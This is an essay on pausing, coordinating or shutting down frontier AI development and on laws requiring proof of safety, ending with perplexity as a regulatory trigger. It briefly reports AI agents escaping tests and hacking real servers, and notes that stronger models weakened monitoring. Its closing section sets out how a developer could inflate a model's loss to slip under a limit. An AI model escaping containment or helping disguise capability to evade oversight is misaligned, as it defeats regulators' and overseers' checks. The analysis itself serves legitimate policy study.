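We can also use the model to see what happens when one of the five fully informed teams drops out before choosing its precautions. If the leader leaves, the average risk stays at 67 percent, because the new leader's average margin over the next team is the same as the old leader's. If the runner-up leaves, the leader's average margin doubles and the risk falls to about 38 percent. Stopping does not raise the risk in either case, but the model cannot refute the objection, because it gives all the teams the same values, while the objection assumes that the company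 that stops cares more about safety than the others.

### When stopping alone is worth the risk

A company can also affect the risk by persuading others to follow. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if every company continues, 23 percent if only the careful company stops, and 5 percent if its example leads the others to stop. These figures are invented. If *q* is the chance that the others follow, the risk after stopping is, in percentage points,

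23(1 − *q*) + 5*q* = 23 − 18*q*.

This is below 20 when *q* is greater than 3/18, or one in six. Stopping alone can therefore reduce the expected risk even if the others will probably carry on. In general, the required chance is the extra risk from stopping alone, divided by the difference between the risk when one company stops and the risk when all do. It is very sensitive to the inputs:

| Risk if all continue | Risk if one stops alone | Risk if the others follow | Chance of being followed must exceed |
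|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 21% | 5% | 6% |
| 20% | 30% | 5% | 40% |
| 20% | 23% | 15% | 38% |
| 20% | 23% | 19% | 75% |
| 20% | 19% | 5% | Any chance will do |

The risk if the others follow depends on how long they stop and what they do during the pause. If they stopped for six weeks and then resumed as before, a risk of 19 percent might be more realistic than 5 percent, and the chance that they follow would need to be at least three in four. In the last row, the company that stops is as dangerous as its rivals, so stopping lowers the risk even if no rival follows. The example also assumes that either all the rivals follow or none do, but some might stop while others sped up.

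There is little good evidence about whether rivals would follow a company that stopped. No leading developer paused after the 2023 open letter, so the others had no pause to follow. Anthropic did not join OpenAI's pause in August 2026, but that pause was short and meant to repair OpenAI's own systems. Neither case shows how rivals would respond if a leading company halted for a long time, published its evidence and asked others to join. Williams and Freund think that such a pause by Anthropic could have prompted joint action. Whether closing altogether would send a stronger signal is a separate question.

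### Promises to stop together

A company can avoid the 23 percent risk of stopping alone by promising to stop only if the others do. It carries on if they refuse, so the risk in the example is 20 − 15*q* percent, where *q* is the chance that the promise succeeds, and is never above 20 percent. The drawback is that each company may wait for the others to stop first. If a company that stopped first had a 50 percent chance of being followed, the risk would be 14 percent. A conditional promise would need a 40 percent chance of success to reduce the risk as much.

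In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It adds that a credible pause would have to cover several countries and would need agreed rules on what starts it, what ends it and who judges. This expectation is weaker than a promise, but it gives rivals a reason to ask Anthropic what terms it would accept.

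Employees could make a similar bargain without waiting for their companies. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers pledge to stop working on frontier AI if enough of their colleagues make the same pledge, so no one would have to give up a career without making a difference.

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out the most detailed scheme for companies. Under this scheme, developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and tell the other developers, who would stop work on similar models. They would also restrict access to similar models already in use and hold back related research. Work would resume only after researchers had analysed the danger, put safeguards in place and met a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered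 the pause.

Under this scheme, OpenAI's conclusion in August 2026 that Astra probably met the company's Critical threshold for hacking could have stopped work on comparable models at Anthropic and Google. But because the scheme starts as an if-then commitment, inconclusive test results would not trigger a pause. Once a pause had begun, though, the developers would have to show that it was safe to resume.

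Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead later assessed how likely each would be to break American competition law:

| Version | What binds the developers | Who decides when to resume | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Each developer | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract, with penalties | The developers together | High |
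| Mutual auditor | Contracts with one shared auditor | The auditor | In between |
| Required pausing | The law | A regulator | Largely removed |

Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor best balanced what would help with what companies might accept, and wanted a legal requirement eventually. They also saw that a company might abuse the scheme by triggering a pause to catch up or, if it was ahead, to hold its rivals back. If developers improved their methods during a pause, capabilities might jump when training resumed. *Response to coordinated pausing* adds that companies afraid of falling behind will need a clear reason to agree to pause.

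The leaders' public positions have since moved in this direction. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. Karpf reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. OpenAI made its own proposal for shared limits in November. None of this commits a company to stop, but it weakens the claim that rivals would never cooperate.

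### Why an agreement might be illegal

Antitrust law may forbid AI companies from agreeing to stop together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements but automatically condemn some kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead explains that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

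Appealing to safety might not help in an antitrust case. An American engineering association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more sympathetic when the danger is a global catastrophe, but a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out. If it lost, it could owe three times the damage it had caused.

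The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notices to competitors, compliance checks and penalties for cheating, also make it legally risky because they are evidence of an agreement. European law has a similar prohibition. Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies make their commitments independently and have an auditor tell the others when one fails a test, so that competitors never discuss their plans. This lowers the legal risk but doesn't remove it, because one company's failed test would still restrict another company's products.

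The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead would like new guidance to cover safety pauses. But that guidance would not bind state attorneys general, who can bring their own cases. A law requiring developers to stop would be a cleaner solution, because companies do not conspire by obeying a law. Felstead doubts that Congress will pass one soon. He also does not want a general exemption from competition law, which exists because companies often have selfish reasons to restrict output. A pause that froze the current ranking would benefit the leading company.

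### A rule for every company

The objection is much weaker against a rule that binds all the leading developers. If they all have to stop, it no longer matters which company is the most careful, and none of them loses influence or research to a rival that carries on. Anthropic's own policy supports this conclusion. The company thinks its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic's reasoning commits it to pushing for stronger regulation, and that it has not done enough of this so far.

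Companies that cheat, and companies in countries without the rule, could still continue. Catching cheats requires inspections. The second problem mainly concerns China. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought the danger of Chinese companies catching up during a pause was overstated. They expected pauses to be short, American export controls to keep advanced chips scarce, and fear of the Communist Party to discourage Chinese companies from building frontier language models. The last reason now looks weak. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and dozens of strong developers in China. An agreement that covered only one or two Chinese companies would therefore leave many others free to continue.

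The American lead limits how long a national halt could last without Chinese agreement. If the lead is nine months and Chinese developers keep up their pace, they would catch up nine months into the halt. It could take longer, because they have learned partly from American models and a halt would leave them no newer ones to learn from. 祁 argues that American companies are already restricting this kind of learning, forcing the developers behind them to rely more on their own data, computing power and methods.

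*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) objects even to a coordinated slowdown. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a joint pause as an extremely complex form of arms control. Both concerns are more serious for a halt of several years than for one that ends while the United States is still ahead.

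The earlier formula also works for countries. Suppose that if all American developers halted for three months, the risk would rise from 20 to 20.5 percent if China continued, but fall to 5 percent if China halted too. The American halt would then be worthwhile if the chance that China would follow was just over 3 percent. If the halt lasted until the American lead disappeared, the risk of stopping alone might rise to 30 percent, and the chance that China would follow would need to be 40 percent. A national rule could therefore begin without China, but the case for keeping it would weaken each month unless China joined or developers produced the missing evidence of safety.

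## Closing a company altogether

In June, Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, proposed a more drastic step than a halt. He argued in *A frontier AI company should shut down* (Dickens, 2026) that one leading company, no matter which, should close and announce that it did not want to build "the thing that kills us all". He thought governments and rivals would find that much harder to ignore than another warning.

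### Three kinds of shutdown

People use "shutting down" to mean three things. A company could stop training frontier models but keep selling the ones it has. It could give up commercial work and spend all its remaining money on safety research and on persuading other developers to cooperate. Or it could dissolve, which means paying its debts and ceasing to exist.

| What ends | What continues | Who must agree | What rivals could gain |
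|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Sales, and work on existing models | The board | Staff who want to build new models |
| All commercial work | Safety research and lobbying, until the money runs out | The board, and in practice the creditors | Customers, chips and some staff |
| The company itself | Nothing, once it has settled its debts | The board and a majority of shareholder votes | Customers, chips, staff and perhaps the model weights |

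Dickens calls for closure, but suggests in the same post that spending everything on safety and coordination might be an alternative. Several people who discussed the post preferred to end only frontier training. One suggested that Anthropic could stop at its Mythos 5 generation and make those models more reliable. Another proposed ending only pre-training, but worried that the company would then rely more on reinforcement learning, which might encourage worse behaviour.

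### The case for closing

Dickens's argument has five premises:

1. Powerful AI could end the human race, and nobody knows how to make it safe.
2. Companies say that competition prevents them from slowing down, and they have given no reason to expect this to change.
3. If a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed out of fear of its own product, governments would take the danger more seriously.
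4. Closure would also show other companies that cooperation might be possible.
5. The world would lose little useful safety research.

He concludes that closing is better than racing ahead while doing some safety research. He admits that closing by itself probably would not lead to good regulation or a joint slowdown.

The second premise looks weaker now than it did in June. OpenAI has since paused some of its training and Anthropic has delayed a model, so competition does not rule out every slowdown. Dickens could fairly reply that delays of weeks are not enough if alignment turns out to be very hard. Amodei rejects the comparison behind the argument. He thinks the risk depends on how people build AI, and that a careful company can make the total risk lower than it would be without that company. If he is right about Anthropic, closing it would raise the total risk.

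The third premise relies on what economists call a costly signal, an action that is convincing because someone who did not believe the message would not make the sacrifice it requires. Warnings require little sacrifice by comparison. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic reportedly filed to sell shares, at a valuation near $1 trillion, only days before its June report discussed slowing down. A company that closed would give up that value.

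### What the public would conclude

Some of Dickens's readers thought that people would take a closure as an admission of commercial failure, or as the first sign of an AI bubble bursting. Whether they would depends on the company's finances. Suppose officials think there is a 10 percent chance that a company's leaders have become convinced that their work is too dangerous. Leaders who are convinced close the company 20 percent of the time, and other leaders close it 1 percent of the time. When the company closes, the chance that its leaders were convinced rises to

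(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 69 percent.

If the company were struggling and had a 10 percent chance of closing anyway, the figure would be only 18 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a struggling company's closure would be a poor signal.

Anthropic would send a better signal by closing, because few people would blame a lack of money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's disclosure to investors, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

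However, a costly signal shows only that the company is sincere. Officials might decide that its leaders are sincere but wrong, and one reader expected the press to treat any very expensive safety measure as madness. A company that closed would therefore need to publish the evidence that had changed its leaders' minds, in enough detail for outsiders to check.

Another reader imagined a rival's chief executive telling investors the next day that AI was now so powerful that a competitor had shut down, but that his own company had a new safety technique and they should invest in it. By saying this, the rival would at least concede the danger and invite regulators to ask for proof. Until a law required that proof, though, the rival could keep the customers it won. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. If it closed, much of that business would go to OpenAI and Google,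 which could spend the money on training. A company that ended only its frontier training would keep its customers for as long as its old models were good enough.

### Staff, chips and weights

Some readers expected other companies to hire the staff. One reader replied that surprisingly few people understand the danger well, so progress would slow meaningfully if Anthropic's researchers refused to work on capabilities elsewhere. But nothing would require them to refuse. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are headquartered, does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor.

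If Anthropic closed, the chips it uses would almost certainly go to someone else. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing includes $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts its total commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, of which $70.7 billion falls due within twelve months. Google, which supplies Anthropic with computing capacity and owns about 13 percent of the company, is also one of its main competitors and could use the capacity Anthropic gave up to train Gemini.

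These debts also limit the plan to spend everything on safety. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed, by Mowshowitz's count, and Zinner reports that it kept about $117 billion from the share sale. The total of about $248 billion would be an enormous budget for safety research, but it is little more than a quarter of what the company has promised its suppliers. Without revenue, Anthropic would have to find other tenants for most of its computing capacity before it could spend the money freely.

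A company can delete its weights, which would prevent anyone from using them but also end research on those models. Creditors who feared a loss would probably object, because the weights are among the most valuable things a dissolving company could sell. One reader expected the United States government to demand the weights, chips and research for national security, while another thought the chance of this was about even. If a closure plan does not settle what happens to the weights, a less careful owner could acquire a dangerous model.

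Dissolving might still be worth these losses if it sent a strong enough signal to other companies. In the earlier invented example, the risk of catastrophe was 20 percent if every company continued, 23 percent if one stopped alone and 5 percent if the others followed. Suppose that dissolving raises the 23 percent to 25 percent, because rivals gain staff and chips. If a company only ended frontier training, and there was a 20 percent chance that the others would follow, the risk would be 19.4 percent. Dissolving would need a 28 percent chance of being followed to bring the risk down to the same level. There is no direct evidence that it would have that effect, since Dickens's readers could not find any company that had closed for comparable reasons. The nearest case they found was Patagonia, the clothing company, which stayed in business after its owners gave 98 percent of its stock, all of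 it non-voting, to a climate non-profit in 2022.

### What the law allows

Investors would probably sue. Dickens argues that fear of a lawsuit is a terrible excuse for risking everyone's life. The legal risk is also smaller than it sounds for Anthropic, because it is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

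Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, protects directors who strike this balance if their decision is informed and free of conflicts of interest, and if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. A board that ended frontier training after documenting the danger would have a strong defence. Directors of an ordinary corporation such as Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, have wide discretion over business decisions but, unlike Anthropic's directors, must justify a halt by its long-term value to shareholders. They could still do so, since a global catastrophe would also harm shareholders.

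Ending a training programme is a business decision, so Anthropic's board can make it without asking shareholders. Dissolving the company is harder because, under Delaware's default rule, a majority of the whole board must propose it and shareholders with a majority of the votes must then approve it. The company has to pay its debts or set money aside for them before shareholders receive anything.

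At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote. The Trust's directors could propose dissolving the company, but they would need the founders' votes to carry it out. If most of the founders could not agree, their share's votes would follow those of the public shareholders, and people who had just bought stock are unlikely to vote to close the company.

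The Trust has less control than its four seats suggest. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can choose directors willing to stop, but cannot order a stop themselves. Mowshowitz considers the Trust a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its four current members are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

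Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 changed who can override the Trust. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the Trust, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. Mowshowitz reads the new rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Outside investors now have too few votes to block a closure that the founders support.

Shareholders of a listed company can sue more easily, though. To challenge how an unlisted public benefit corporation has balanced its duties, shareholders must together hold 2 percent of its shares. At the $965 billion valuation that Anthropic (2026) announced in May, 2 percent was worth about $19 billion. Shareholders of a listed company need only $2 million in shares. The listing also gave Anthropic many new investors who bought shares based on its stated plans. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core of those plans is to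 have AI improve itself, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed.

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has more direct power over it. Under terms that the attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted in October 2025, the Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. A committee of the Foundation can also block a model's release even when the company's own thresholds would allow it.

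On paper, this is a better basis for stopping than Anthropic's, but the Foundation owned about a quarter of the company at the time, so closing it would destroy most of the Foundation's wealth. The terms could also change. One critic told Fortune he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify them should the structure make it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation.

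### OpenAI's board in November 2023

A frontier developer's board has once used its legal powers against the wishes of investors and staff. On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Investors had no vote. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Within five days Altman was reinstated and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

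One participant in the discussion of Dickens's post cited Altman's dismissal as proof that a shutdown had already failed, claiming that the board tried to close OpenAI around 2024 in reaction to early reasoning models. The date is wrong, and the evidence does not support the rest. The board appointed an interim chief executive the day it dismissed Altman, which suggests that it intended the company to keep operating. Emmett Shear, who took over that role two days later, said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal and attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development, although OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings.

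The claim probably grew out of two reports from that week. Employees alleged in their letter that directors had said allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board about a possible breakthrough in reasoning, but The Verge's sources disputed that the board had received any such warning. Even if both reports were accurate, they would show only that some directors were willing to see OpenAI fail, not that they aimed to close it.

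The crisis is still useful evidence about closure. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not keep the staff, and Microsoft already had broad rights to OpenAI's technology. If the directors had held out, much of OpenAI's work might have continued inside Microsoft. But they had removed a popular leader and barely explained why. If founders announced a closure and published their reasons, they would face less resistance. The crisis is therefore a stronger warning for a board that acts against its chief executive than for founders and directors who agree to close.

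### "We would stop"

In November 2026 Amodei wrote that he believes people can build AI safely, and added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a notable statement from the head of a leading developer, but he did not specify whether Anthropic would stop training models, stop selling them or close altogether, or whose belief would count.

It could also permit far more risk than a conditional halt would. Suppose that Anthropic's leaders are 90 percent confident that they can build the next systems safely. They would need new evidence favouring the opposite view by 9 to 1 to reach even odds, and by 81 to 1 to become 90 percent sure that they could not. A conditional halt with a limit of 1 percent would already require the company to stop, because the leaders' own estimate leaves a 10 percent chance of failure.

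If a company would close under some circumstances but not yet, Dickens asks what those circumstances are, how anyone would know they had arrived, and why anyone should expect the company to follow through. Amodei's sentence answers none of these questions. To make a better promise, Anthropic would name a condition that outsiders can observe, such as failure to meet a stated alignment test by a stated date. It would also name a judge outside the company and say what would happen to the weights and chips. It would then know before the crisis whether its founders, directors and creditors would agree.

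Without such terms, the promise depends on people changing their minds when they have strong reasons not to. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio found this hard. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he wrote that motivated reasoning had led him to believe what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. He changed course only after ChatGPT came out.

### Leaving instead of closing

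In an essay that the newsletter Transformer published on 8 October 2026, Bengio calls on researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Employees can leave without a board vote. He argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also thinks that no company or country is prepared to build AI safely, and that sufficient regulation will not arrive in time.

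He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all the information and resources that only insiders have. He also has an interest in people leaving, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and says it needs people. That does not make his argument wrong, and LawZero offers an alternative to readers who think safety research is possible only at a frontier company. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

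Closing a company stops its careless researchers as well as its careful ones, but an appeal to conscience mostly persuades the careful ones to leave. If a tenth of a company's staff left and most of them worked on safety, its models might improve almost as fast as before, with fewer people checking them. Departures would slow the race more if they came from the teams that make models more capable. Bengio addressed his appeal to all the researchers he had trained or influenced, including those on such teams, but people who choose to work on safety are more likely to respond.

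Some employees who leave can keep monitoring the company from outside. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about six weeks before Bengio's appeal to join the evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. In October, Anthropic gave several METR staff almost as much access as an employee has. Someone who leaves to become an evaluator with that access gives up much less knowledge than Bengio's concession implies, and can tell the public things that an employee might have to keep quiet.

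## Laws and shared rules that would require proof before proceeding

Unlike a company's promise to stop, a law can bind every developer within its reach. As of December 2026, the laws that apply to the leading American developers mostly require them to assess risks and report what they find. Only the European Union's law lets a regulator take a frontier model off the market, and none clearly lets a regulator stop a training run.

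### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires these developers to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It does not require them to wait if they can't tell whether they have reduced the risks enough.

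The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and Article 93 also lets it require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can demand extra safeguards after an evaluation only if it has a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, so an inconclusive evaluation would not be enough.

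The Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, is much closer to a conditional halt. A company that signs the code's safety chapter decides in advance how much systemic risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. It may then continue developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. A company in doubt should therefore stop work on the model, including training. But the company sets the limit and judges whether the risks are within it, and signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

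Whether the Act covers accidents during testing is disputed. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

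The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". The agents did attack real servers, but the Act defines real-world testing as trying a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory to collect data, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly. The Commission would have a better argument if one of the models was already on sale in Europe. If the lawyers are right, the Act, like any rule that begins at release, doesn't cover accidents like this one during development.

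### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it, publish a report when they release a new model, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

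SB 53 can make a company's own promise to stop enforceable, though it does not let any official stop training or release. If a company's published framework says that training halts at a certain capability threshold, the company breaks the law by continuing past it. This gives cautious companies a reason to keep firm promises out of their frameworks. A company may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

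New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The final act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

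Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar ban in an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Under either ban, the state would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, so neither would have been a conditional halt.

| Rule | Can it stop training? | Can it stop release? | What must developers disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not clearly | Yes, by order of the Commission | Technical documents and serious incidents, to regulators |
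| EU Code of Practice | Yes, unless the signatory determines that the risk is acceptable | Yes, unless the signatory determines that the risk is acceptable | A safety framework and model reports, to the Commission |
| California's SB 53 | No, but a promise in the company's framework is enforceable | No, with the same exception | Frameworks and model reports to the public, incidents to the state |
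| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Safety framework to the public, incidents to the state |

China already requires a government check before companies release generative AI to the Chinese public. Since 2023, they have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. These checks mostly cover political and other prohibited content, so they give little assurance that an AI system will stay under human control.

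### Amodei's five principles

The legislation that Amodei outlined in November 2026 would cover the stages that these laws leave out. According to a summary by the technology writer Michael Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, developers would have to assess each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, because an unreleased model can go wrong or be stolen as easily as a released one.

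Government agencies, or third parties they license, would then test models for dangers involving biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. The government could block a training run as well as a release. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret. His third principle would place evaluators inside the companies.

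The fourth is the waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much stronger model may help build its successors. Its effect depends on the pace of AI research. If a new generation takes *T* days to develop and the developer makes no progress during a wait of *w* days, progress slows to *T*/(*T* + *w*) of its earlier speed. With a 75-day wait, a developer that needs 180 days per generation slows by 29 percent, and one that needs only 30 days slows by 71 percent. However fast research becomes, a 90-day wait allows at most four such generations a year, while Anthropic's own 14-day version would allow up to 26.

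The actual slowdown would be smaller because staff and older models can keep working during the wait. Even so, a fixed delay has the most effect when AI is improving itself fastest, which is when people most need time to check the results. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own delay could grow over time.

In September, Amodei considered two methods for his last principle, pacing the frontier. The government could limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or it could block models that reach capability thresholds without safety and security measures to match. He now prefers thresholds, run by a qualified agency, because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh points out that this principle and the power to block training together come close to a licence to train,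 since the agency could stop a training run even when no danger is imminent.

If an agency may block only models that present an unacceptable risk, a developer can proceed when the risk is uncertain. A law that requires matching safeguards once a model passes a threshold could instead make the developer stop when it is unclear whether the safeguards match, but only if it requires the developer to show that they do.

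Amodei also wants any federal law to be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). States could then go further in most areas, and New York could restore the ban it removed. Mowshowitz agrees, and would let federal law override state law on frontier safety only for the specific matters the federal law already covers.

### Altman and Brockman's limits

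Altman and Brockman published their proposal the same day. They say that keeping people in control of the future is the reason both to build AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as confidence in safety and people's own abilities grow, but only if developers showed sufficient safeguards at each threshold.

They argue for shared rules because a company that holds back alone can fall behind, whereas under common rules each company would know what its rivals have to do. But Parekh notes that they propose no role for government, no waiting period and no enforcement. Without any of these, a company under commercial pressure could decide for itself that its safeguards were sufficient.

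*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) observes that the rule would require separate judgements about whether a model has reached a threshold and whether people can monitor it well enough for work to continue. Perplexity, the measure that Altman and Brockman suggest, could help only with the first.

### Perplexity as a trigger

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use it to compare their models and to set shared safety standards. Developers would commit not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached concrete milestones.

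A model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity, or loss, is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*,

and its perplexity is *e*^*L*. Suppose that a model gave the four correct tokens in a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its log-perplexity is 1.04 and its perplexity about 2.8, as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave all four a probability of 1/2 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

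According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. These small differences add up because they apply to every token. Over 1,000 tokens, a model at 0.76 gives the correct text a probability about 10^65 times higher than a model at 0.91 does.

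Loss has an important advantage as a trigger, because developers can often forecast it before a large run by training much smaller models. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. A developer can also track the loss during training and stop as it nears the limit. By contrast, everyone may have to guess whether a model will cross a threshold for hacking ability until the model exists.

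The measure is also somewhat related to safety, because OpenAI's researchers found that better text prediction was linked to weaker monitoring. A fall in loss is therefore a good time to check whether monitoring still works.

A limit could start to apply soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. The trend is uncertain because OpenAI admits that its test data, taken from its own code, is small. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the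 measurement.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed Pachocki's data and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that loss does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. In his examples, reported in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

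Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing most of the progress that OpenAI made up to late 2025.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this gap from open-weight reasoning models. Models with the same perplexity improved 52 percent as fast as the best open models overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If that rate carried over to the leading companies, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a cap. Ivanov doubts that it would carry over exactly, because companies that could no longer improve pre-training would put more effort into everything else.

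Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives a probability of zero to every word containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite. An auditor would notice that, but subtler tricks would work. Suppose a model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 gives one token in every hundred a probability of 1/2. If its developer trained it to give those tokens a probability of one in a million instead, its log-perplexity would rise to about 0.89, close to GPT-4's.

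Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors review the training methods and data, and try to bring out hidden abilities. They admit that legitimate changes to training can also alter the score, so it may be unclear what counts as cheating. A shared set of test data would make it easier to compare companies.

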